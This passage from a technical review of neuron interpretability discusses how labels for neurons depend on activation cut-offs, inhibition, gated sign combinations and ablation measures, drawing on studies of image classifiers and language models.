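Haider and colleagues defined a band as the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations for a class. They chose 2.5 on the assumption that the activations follow a bell curve, in which case the band covers nearly 99% of them. When they checked, most neurons' activations came reasonably close to a bell curve.

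Bands this wide overlap even when the classes have clearly different averages. The table shows the case of two classes with bell curves of equal width.

| Distance between the two means | Share of the second class that falls in the first class's band |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 93% |
| 2σ | 69% |
| 3σ | 31% |
| 5σ | 0.6% |

An activation inside the "business" band is therefore poor evidence that a text is about business unless the other classes lie far away.

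One experiment tested the bands by trying to remove the model's ability to identify a target class. One version set the selected neurons to zero on every text. The other set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the band for the target class. For news articles in GPT-2, zeroing every activation reduced accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target class and 16 points on the others. Zeroing only the band reduced it by 85 and 6 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the bands partly separate the classes, because sparing a random selection of activations should have restored accuracy on the target class as well as on the others.

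The separation was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model. Both methods reduced accuracy on the target class by about 93 points. On the other classes, zeroing only the band reduced accuracy by 48 points, compared with 66 for zeroing everything. Many texts about other subjects must have produced activations inside the target band. The bands are useful for reducing side effects, but they overlap too much to be called separate.

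Which neurons count as polysemantic in this study also depends heavily on the choice of classes. Haider and colleagues called a neuron polysemantic if it was among the top 30% for more than one class. For positive and negative film reviews, the two sets of top neurons overlapped by more than 60%. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both sets, and few people would say it responds to unrelated things.

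### The 2026 reply: weak activations as offshoots

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern language models have a single main job, and that their weaker responses usually extend it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including many that also have minor offshoots of that job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with different positive and negative meanings counts as two cases. About 7% of poles combine two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

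Earlier estimates were much lower. Cammarata notes that when Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to things such as stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to things such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata says that looking at weaker activations tends to add more related things, and has less effect on whether the neuron is understandable at all.

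The labelling tool mistakenly classed some activations as unrelated. The Titanic neuron sometimes fired because the next word was going to be "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, which seemed to have nothing to do with ships. In Cammarata's experience, a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always reveals a similar explanation.

Cammarata calls the process that produces the offshoots recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts responding to a neighbouring one, then to a neighbour of that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in a subsection of the CLIP study, before Cammarata had watched neurons develop during training.

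This explains some strange combinations, but it also makes "related" very broad. Someone shown only "iy" and "do it yourself" probably wouldn't guess that they belonged to one neuron, because the connection is clear only with the step between them. With enough intermediate steps, almost any two concepts can seem related, so judges need a way to avoid finding links by chance. One option is to pair the strong activations of one neuron with the weak activations of another, mix these false pairs with real ones, and see whether judges rate the real pairs as more closely related.

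Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on a single score. The 90% estimate depends on how far the audit goes into the weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata also looked more closely at strong activations in smaller samples and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is easier to meet than having one main job, because a neuron with two related jobs passes it.

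### Different inputs with the same output

Even if the inputs that activate a neuron are unrelated, its output could still justify treating it as a single unit. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) emphasise in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total that later layers read. A negative activation reverses the vector's direction.

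A neuron that responds to different inputs at different strengths still adds the same output vector at every positive strength, only in different amounts. This is how the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can respond to both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap tested such interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports treating the output vector as part of the label.

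The same reasoning applies to neuron 136 in ResNet-50. After its last convolutional stage, the network averages each channel over the image and multiplies the average by one fixed weight for each of the 1,000 categories. Neuron 136 therefore raises the scores of the same categories whether it responds to skis or to dogs, and raises them less when it fires less. Reading the weights would show how its response to a poodle affects the classification. If the largest weights belong to winter categories, the response is an error that other neurons have to correct. If they belong to both winter and dog categories, the response provides some evidence for each, and other neurons have to distinguish between them.

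A shared output doesn't make the inputs easier to predict, however. The label "adds John" describes what the neuron contributes, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing about both the password cracker and the Gospel. The same vector can also have different effects in different contexts, because later layers combine it with everything else in the running total.

In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, without training a new classifier. The neurons they chose generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Responses to irrelevant text could be one reason they did worse than trained classifiers, since a detector also has to avoid firing on harmless inputs.

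Tigges and colleagues, in their companion paper to Cammarata's essay, also moved away from judging neurons by whether their inputs look alike. They note that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as one concept. They therefore grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them, and called each group a mode. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. They also found that they could describe stronger activations more precisely, in agreement with La Rosa and colleagues and with Oikarinen and Weng.

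### How much depends on definitions?

The headline figures seem to conflict, but they answer different questions.

| Source | Part of the range | What counts as coherent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Top 0.5% | Related concepts in one formula | 69% coherent |
| La Rosa and colleagues | All non-zero activations, in five ranges | Related concepts in all five formulas | About 15% coherent |
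| Cammarata | Strong and some weaker activations of one pole | One main job, with related offshoots | About 90% coherent |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributed to the output | No two unrelated concepts added at once | About 99% or more coherent |

An invented neuron based on the Titanic example shows how much the definitions could matter. Suppose it fires on 10,000 passages, its activations have an exponential tail with a mean of 1, and a labeller sorts the passages into three classes.

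| Activation | Passages | The Titanic | Other voyages and steam technology | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 67 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 to 5 | 1,286 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Below 2 | 8,647 | 2% | 28% | 70% |

The figures below give, for each cut-off, the share of passages above it that fit a narrow label, "the Titanic", and the share that fit a broad one, "voyages and steam technology, especially the Titanic".

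| Cut-off | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 90% |
| 0 | 6% | 38% |

The two labels are almost equally good with a cut-off of 5. With a cut-off of 2, one researcher could report that the neuron mostly responds to things other than its label while another reports one clear theme, and both would be describing the same passages correctly. Much of the disagreement between the older studies and the 2026 reply could arise this way, since the first table combines results that use different cut-offs and standards of relatedness.

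But the last row depends on more than definitions. Even the broad label fails on 62% of the passages, because most weak activations in this invented neuron have nothing to do with ships or steam. Cammarata's examples suggest that many weak activations in real neurons are related to the strong ones, but a few examples can't establish what share of all weak activations are related. La Rosa and colleagues covered the weakest activations, but their score can't reliably distinguish an unrelated response from noise. To find out whether real neurons resemble the invented one, someone would have to draw weak activations at random, fix the categories in advance, and sort the passages without seeing their activation levels.

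The networks also differ. La Rosa and colleagues' figure of 85% comes from a small image classifier, while Cammarata's figure comes from a language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata argues that changes in network design have made neurons easier to interpret, so each figure could be about right for its own network.

Choosing the cut-off is also difficult. Cammarata opposes using one standard threshold for all neurons and prefers to set it by each neuron's sparsity and range. This makes sense if some neurons fire on one token in a thousand and others on one in ten. But it also makes it easier for the auditor to stop looking where the label stops fitting, unless the auditor sets each neuron's cut-off before reading the examples.

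A more objective approach is to ignore activations that the model can do without. Tigges and colleagues found that one model lost little when they removed all but its strongest activations. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep on every token for the same loss of accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Although its share was smaller, the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A cut-off that excludes only unimportant activations in one model could therefore exclude important ones in another, so a label that fits every activation above the cut-off might still miss some that the model needs.

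## What do zero and negative activations reveal?

The dispute over weak activations concerns inputs on which a neuron fires, but a ReLU neuron outputs zero on most inputs. A curve detector can output zero because the input contains no curve, or because the input contains both things that excite the neuron and things that inhibit it, and the two cancel.

### How a zero hides a conflict

Take an invented ReLU neuron with no bias term. It receives one exciting and one inhibiting contribution from the layer before.

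| Input | Exciting contribution | Inhibiting contribution | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong conflict | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly inhibition | +10 | −60 | −50 | 0 |

The neuron outputs zero on all three inputs. The pre-activation distinguishes the third input from the other two, but not the first from the second, because their positive and negative contributions add up to the same value. Without the inhibiting pattern, the neuron's activation would be 1 on the first input and 50 on the second.

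### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Hamblin and colleagues searched for inputs of the second kind in InceptionV1. They call an image maximally tense if it strongly excites and strongly inhibits a neuron at the same time. To find such images, they calculated how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributed to the target neuron's pre-activation. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes as that activation rises. They then added up the positive contributions to get E⁺, and the sizes of the negative ones to get E⁻. This gives two quantities:

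pre-activation ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

total attribution = E⁺ + E⁻

The total measures the tension when the two parts are nearly equal. Hamblin and colleagues therefore took images whose pre-activation was just below zero and kept the ten with the largest totals. An image with E⁺ = 50 and E⁻ = 52 has the same pre-activation as one with E⁺ = 1 and E⁻ = 3, but its total is 102 instead of 4.

The first formula is an approximation. In a test on 20 randomly chosen output categories in several image classifiers, its two sides correlated almost perfectly when the contributions were measured at most of the layers. The correlation was much weaker at the pixels, and in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations.

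Their main example was 3b:379, which has opposing curves at the two ends of its range. Crops with almost no excitation or inhibition showed patches of plain colour. In some of the tense crops, a curve in one place excited the neuron while a curve elsewhere inhibited it. In the rest, excitation and inhibition came from the same patch, because different channels in the previous layer responded to it and had opposite effects on 3b:379.

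A heatmap can't explain the second kind, since it highlights the same spot for both excitation and inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues instead optimised two images for each tense photograph, one to bring out the exciting contributions and one to bring out the inhibiting ones. In tests on 20 units in each of five layers, the two sets of images excited and inhibited the units as intended.

### What the top and bottom examples miss

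A labeller with only the top and bottom examples would see the exciting curves and the opposing curves but not the crops in which they compete. Those crops show the purpose of the inhibition. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, however negative it is, so inhibition makes a difference only when the neuron would otherwise have fired, or fired more strongly. In the paper's illustration, a banana neuron would fire at a duck's bill unless something inhibited it.

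The most negative optimised image for another neuron, 3b:9, suggests that smooth, slowly changing areas inhibit it. To see when this matters, Hamblin and colleagues selected the 10,000 photographs with the largest attributions from a set of 100,000 and arranged them by which earlier neurons had contributed. The resulting map showed smooth areas occurring together with patterns that excite 3b:9, and in these cases the inhibition kept the neuron's activation moderate.

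The bottom examples are also hard to interpret in later layers. In the first layer they are often the top examples with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In mixed5a the pairing of top and bottom examples looked arbitrary. The researchers tested this on 48 people, using 15 directions in each of three layers. Participants saw six top examples, then tried to pick another top example and the bottom example from nine new images. They identified the top example well in every layer, but identified the bottom one significantly better in the first layer than in the two later layers.

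Tense images might also explain an unresolved result from the curve study. Neuron 3b:379 did not activate on some of the photographs that Cammarata classed as curves. Cammarata may have misclassified them, or they may have contained both a suitable curve and an opposing one. Calculating E⁺ and E⁻ for these photographs would show whether the neuron had received strong excitation.

Tension is a less reliable guide in deeper layers. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the absolute value of each of six inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, the inputs had to share neurons, and an input could both excite and inhibit an unrelated output. The inhibition cancelled interference. A tense image may therefore contain nothing that helps explain the neuron.

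The researchers found signs of the same problem in InceptionV1. Twenty randomly chosen units in a layer had almost entirely different top-activating images, but in the deeper layers the images with the largest attributions were often the same from unit to unit. Some images, such as dog faces and emergency vehicles, were among the 100 largest for at least 15 of the 20 units or directions sampled. The researchers attributed this to superposition, though Cammarata disputes its role in InceptionV1. Whatever the cause, an image with large attributions for most of a layer's units is weak evidence about what any one of them does.

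### Neurons that respond to an absence

Inhibition can also be part of what a neuron detects. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron with a positive weight from a Border Collie detector and a negative weight from a Leonberger detector would respond to "Border Collie and no Leonberger", but its top examples would show only Border Collies.

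To test for such neurons in trained classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before classification, and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activation in two of the networks.

| Patch pasted into the image | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
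| One that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches control for the fact that any pasted square makes a photograph slightly unnatural. They had little effect, while the least-activating patches removed about two thirds of the activation in VGG19. This is good evidence that the bottom examples contain patterns that actively suppress a channel. But the researchers chose those patches because they had the lowest activations, so the figures don't show how often ordinary photographs contain patterns that suppress a channel this strongly.

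The experiment also clarifies what "NOT" means in a neuron's label. Mu and Andreas, and later La Rosa and colleagues, used formulas that can include terms like "AND NOT dog". Such a term means that the neuron's activations don't overlap with dogs in the dataset. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that followed "NOT" in Mu and Andreas's formulas, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same channels. A neuron can therefore fail to fire on dogs without dogs inhibiting it. Labels based on activations after ReLU can't distinguish inhibition from a lack of response, because both appear as zeros.

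Hesse and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, the least-activating patches for channels important to one class often showed a closely related class. They illustrated this pattern with three selected channels. The finding may be compatible with the arbitrary pairs that Hamblin and colleagues saw in the later layers of InceptionV1, a different network, despite the apparent conflict. If another large dog inhibits a Border Collie neuron most, people who look for the opposite of a Border Collie will choose the wrong picture.

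Ignoring the absence of a feature can leave an error in a model uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then applied a standard correction to discourage the model from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The model still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for both raised this to 43%.

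### Four sign combinations in a gated neuron

The gated neurons in many current language models can have strongly negative activations, which affect later layers as much as positive ones of the same size. In SwiGLU, a common gated design, the two dot products with the token's vector x and the resulting activation are:

g = w_gate · x  and  u = w_in · x

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Either factor can be negative. If g = 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 when u = 3 and −5.3 when u = −3. If g = −1, SiLU(g) is about −0.27, so the activation is −0.8 when u = 3 and 0.8 when u = −3. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive factors or two negative ones.

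The sign of the activation is also partly a convention. Reversing both w_in and the output vector flips the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A labeller therefore has no principled reason to examine only the most positive activations. For example, Shone and Dunlap report that the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only negative activations when its gate is open.

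In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) introduced a tool that shows the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations separately. They ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination occurred in every neuron. They describe neuron 9634 in the last layer in the most detail, and had found it by examining its weights. Its output vector closely matches the model's representation of the word "again", while w_gate and w_in both point in roughly the opposite direction.

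Most activations were negative, which Gerstner and Schütze did not expect. Since the two sets of input weights are so similar, they thought g and u would usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive.

| g | u | Effect on "again" | Share of activations | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Raises it | About 15%, together with − + | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | Lowers it | 67.7% | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
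| − | + | Lowers it | About 15%, together with + + | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | Raises it | 17.3% | "Again" is the next word, or a plausible one |

The weights explain the last row. When the token's vector already points towards "again", both dot products are negative. Their product is therefore positive, so the neuron adds more of "again" and strengthens a prediction the model was already making. This happens, for example, on the word "once", which often precedes "again".

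Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious connection between "again" and the adverbs in the second row. The neuron may lower the score of "again" where a different adverb fits better, but they didn't test this.

A list of the most positive activations would not have shown the clearest pattern. Activations with two positive factors reached 3.48, while those with two negative factors never exceeded 1.58. Because SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, a double negative can reach 1.58 only if u is about −5.7 or lower. Yet the frequencies imply that double negatives make up more than half of this neuron's positive activations. Sampling the whole positive range would have turned them up, though mixed with cases that follow no obvious pattern.

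This evidence comes from one neuron, whose examples the researchers judged by eye. The neuron is in the last layer, where an output vector is easiest to translate into words. *GLUScope* doesn't estimate how many neurons have a meaning that appears only in a weaker sign combination. However, the two sets of input weights often seem to work together. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found many neurons in 12 language models that use both sets to double-check the input.

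Kong and colleagues provide broader evidence that negative gates matter. In three gated models, they replaced negative values of g with zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer, choosing those whose values of g had the least bell-shaped distributions. This makes SiLU(g) zero wherever g was negative, so it removes both combinations with a negative gate and leaves the other two alone. The models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Mistral 7B, they had to do the same to about half of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions to make the model equally bad at predicting text, and that had little effect on its grammar. A later version of the paper adds that this control did more damage on tests of other abilities. The small outputs of a nearly closed gate can therefore be important, at least in a few neurons.

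### Labelling each sign and checking the zeros

A labeller can start by collecting examples separately for positive and negative activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron's most negative examples mention places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its most positive ones include "east coast" and "eastern Sierra". A label based on either list alone would be narrower than one based on both. Cammarata's audit also judged positive and negative activations separately.

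Two lists are still too few for a neuron like the one for "again", because the positive list mixes examples where g and u are both positive with examples where both are negative, and ranks them together by size. Grouping the examples by the signs of g and u before ranking them solves this. It takes only modest extra computation, since a single run of the model provides all four lists. Gerstner and Schütze's run covered every neuron in OLMo-7B in about five days on one graphics processor.

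When a neuron in a ReLU network has zero activation, E⁺ and E⁻ can show whether it received strong excitation. In a gated neuron, an activation near zero may only mean that the gate was closed. With g = −10 and u = 50, for example, the activation is about −0.02, even though u is very large. If a labeller suspects that part of the input is suppressing the neuron, the most direct test is to remove that part. If a Border Collie neuron is silent on a photograph of two dogs but fires once the Leonberger is cropped out, its silence on the full photograph was not evidence that the Border Collie was absent.

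## How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations?

The curve-detector study weighted each activation by its size, which assumes that an activation twice as large matters twice as much. Ablation measures the effect directly, by setting a neuron to zero and recording how the network's output changes. Two sets of ablation results seem to conflict. In an image classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's top-activating images account for very little of its effect. In a language model, Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest activations, more than nine tenths of those they studied, and did only modest damage.

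### Ablating every channel of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For each photograph they recorded whether the answer was right, and the loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the correct category. They define a neuron's impact on a photograph x as

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2.

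An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. ΔAcc(x) is the score with the neuron minus the score without it, divided by the number of photographs the intact network gets right. ΔL(x) is the same difference for the loss, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

They then rank the photographs by the channel's mean activation. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total effect that comes from the top fraction β of the ranking:

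TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |I(x)| over all photographs).

If every photograph mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the averages.

| Top photographs | Number | First layer | Last convolutional stage | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
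| 50% | 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 15 has almost nine times the average effect, but together those 15 contribute only about 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The photographs ranked between the top 10% and the top half contribute 46%, and the bottom half contributes another 23%. Oikarinen and Weng compare these figures with the number of images that labelling methods use. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions of neurons, uses the top 15. The preferred version of CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which contribute about 1.5% of the total effect.

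In later layers, more of a channel's effect comes from its strongest activations. In the first layer the effect is spread almost evenly, probably because those channels respond to things like edges and colours, which nearly every photograph contains. A channel in a late layer may respond to skis, which most photographs don't contain.

### What Top Impact counts

Some of the evenness may come from the measure itself. Suppose the intact network gets 40,000 photographs right and has a total loss of 40,000. If removing a neuron raises the loss on one photograph from 0.60 to 0.61 and the answer stays right, the impact is 0.01/80,000. If the same small increase in loss also changes the answer from right to wrong, the impact is 1.01/80,000, 101 times as large. Photographs on which the network was already close to changing its answer therefore count heavily, and they can occur at any activation level.

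Setting a channel to zero also removes its ordinary background level. If a channel averages 0.4 on most photographs and reaches 3 on a few, the later layers were trained with that 0.4 nearly always present. Removing it can disturb the output on thousands of photographs where the channel is near its background level. Replacing the activation with its mean would barely change the output on those photographs, so the measured effect would probably be more concentrated in the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng used the mean as their baseline when they scored explanations, but zero for Top Impact.

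The ranking averages a channel's output over all positions in a photograph, so a low-ranked photograph can still contain a strong activation. On a grid of 49 positions, a channel that outputs 10 at one position and zero elsewhere averages about 0.2, so that photograph ranks below one where the channel outputs 0.5 everywhere. This matters less at the end of the last convolutional stage than in earlier layers, because there the network itself averages each channel over the image before classifying it.

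The most important choice in Top Impact is the absolute value, which means it measures only the size of a neuron's effect, not whether the effect helps. If a neuron makes the answer slightly better on one photograph and slightly worse on the next, both changes count towards its score. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) score the size of a weight's effect on the network's output separately from whether the effect helps.

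None of this justifies labelling a neuron from 15 images. Even in the last stage, where the effect is most concentrated, those images' share of the effect would have to be more than a hundred times what Oikarinen and Weng found to reach a third.

### Zeroing 92.2% of activations in a language model

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

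In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them. On every token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations, set the other 3,776 to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, by 2.9%. If the intact model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058, meaning the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

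Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. This is easier to compare with Top Impact than the 92.2% figure, because it concerns a neuron's activation range rather than the ranking of neurons on a token. It gives top-ten lists only limited support, though, because the two tails together contain 6% of a neuron's activations. For a neuron that processed all of a 10-billion-token corpus, that would be 600 million activations, half of them at the negative end. If the router sent its expert only one token in thirty, the tails would still contain 20 million. Ten examples from the very top could therefore miss nearly everything the neuron does in the tails.

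### Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In the test of 23 open models, inneratom-ai reversed the experiment by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through all their neurons.

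The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest (roughly 1.3 million compared with 37,000), so the number needed still rose steeply. The number also rose in the other families, though less steeply.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
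|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share suggests that a randomly chosen activation is more likely to be dispensable in a large model. But because the number rises, anyone explaining a single prediction by going through its neurons has more of them to read, even if each one is easy to interpret.

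The fall in the share agrees with earlier evidence. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) used a different rule, keeping the largest activations on each token until their sizes added up to a chosen fraction of the total. They then found the largest share of activations they could remove while the model retained 99% of its accuracy. In Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5, larger models could generally lose a larger share, though size alone did not determine how much.

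inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Leaving the shared expert untouched means that all its neurons stay on, and once these count as kept, the share is about 18% instead of 7.8%. If the chosen and shared experts compete in a single ranking, the model has to keep 12%. That is still a small share, and smaller than in any Gemma 3 model, so the correction weakens the headline without reversing it.

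The router complicates any comparison with a dense model. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when K-means sorted the same tokens without the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same explanation may not apply there because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

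### How both results can be true

Oikarinen and Weng's Top Impact ranks the inputs to one neuron, while Goodfire's language-model experiments rank the neurons on one token. In a layer of 100 neurons, eight could output 10 on every token and the other 92 could output 0.1. Keeping only the strongest 8% on each token would do little damage, so the layer would be extremely sparse by Goodfire's test. But each of the eight strong neurons has the same activation on every token. If its effect depends only on its activation, that effect is spread evenly across tokens, and the top 1% of tokens account for exactly 1% of it.

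Some real neurons are a little like this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of "always on" neurons that the researchers kept in place while they tested others. But constant neurons can't explain everything, because Tigges and colleagues attribute most of the influence to the extremes. If neurons all have similar ranges, the two rankings should roughly agree, because when 8% of neurons are strong on each token, the average neuron is strong on 8% of tokens.

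How each study adds up the effects can also explain part of the gap. In an invented example, a layer of 1,000 neurons runs on 1,000 tokens. Each neuron fires strongly on 80 tokens and weakly on the rest, and on each token 80 neurons fire strongly. Removing a strong activation raises the loss by 10 units. Removing a weak one changes the loss by 2 units, raising it slightly more often than lowering it.

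| One neuron's activations | Tokens | Change in loss when removed | Sum of absolute changes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | +10 | 800 | +800 |
| Weak and helpful | 470 | +2 | 940 | +940 |
| Weak and harmful | 450 | −2 | 900 | −900 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,640 | +840 |

By the absolute measure, strong activations, which occur on the top 8% of this neuron's inputs, account for only 30% of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar share for the top 10% of photographs.

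Now suppose the table describes the 1,000 neurons on a single token. Zeroing the weakest 92% raises the loss by 940 − 900 = 40 units, while zeroing the strongest 8% raises it by 800. The weak activations supply 70% of the effect in absolute terms but about 5% of the net benefit. A researcher measuring absolute effect would conclude that the weak activations can't be ignored, while one measuring net benefit would remove them.

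Cancellation like this can happen by chance. If each of the 920 weak changes had an independent, random sign, their sum would typically be about 2 × √920, or 61 units in either direction, although their absolute values add up to 1,840.

The example assumes that the effects of removing neurons add up. In a real network, several neurons may carry the same information, so removing one does little harm even if removing all of them does a lot. Oikarinen and Weng removed one channel at a time, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed thousands of activations together. If redundancy were the main complication, removing activations together should have done more harm than their separate effects suggest. The small rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that most weak activations contributed little to average performance in that model.

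Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement comes from cancellation. Oikarinen and Weng could measure this for ResNet-50 by reporting the signed sum alongside the absolute sum. If the lower half of the ranking kept its 23% share in the signed sum, its effects would be mostly useful, but if the share fell towards zero, most of what Top Impact measured there would be noise.

Some disagreement may remain even then, because the networks are very different. ResNet-50 processes photographs and uses ReLU activations, and Oikarinen and Weng average each channel's response over the whole photograph, which mixes strong and weak positions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processes one token at a time, and it has gated neurons and a router that selects which of them process each token. The effects could plausibly really be more concentrated in Qwen.

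### Selecting neurons by effect

An activation's strength is an imperfect measure of its effect, since a weak activation can matter a great deal if later layers are sensitive to it. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by attribution. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between two versions of a sentence by an estimate of how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. The sentences tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is".

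The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores and set the others to their mean activations. To measure faithfulness, they compared how strongly the model preferred the right verb over the wrong one before and after this change, counting the preference that remained when every neuron was at its mean as zero. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in two thousand of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

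That is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands that inneratom-ai had to keep, but the tasks aren't comparable. Subject–verb agreement is a single behaviour, tested on sentences built from templates, whereas the average loss covers everything in the text. The neurons that Arora and colleagues didn't select also kept their average output, which zeroing would have removed. Because they chose neurons by attribution, their 200 could include some that fired weakly. The result shows that a behaviour can depend on few neurons, but not that those neurons must be firing strongly.

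*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* found even smaller groups, again with the "always on" neurons left in place. Nine neurons handled the plural "-s", another nine handled the choice between "there is" and "there are", and seven handled copying from earlier in the text. The researchers ran these tests on prompts where they had already shown that the group was necessary and sufficient, so the prompts favour small groups.

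Facts seem to be less concentrated. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes it more plausible that removing many small contributions at once could erase a fact, but it doesn't show whether those neurons were firing weakly.

### What an average loss leaves out

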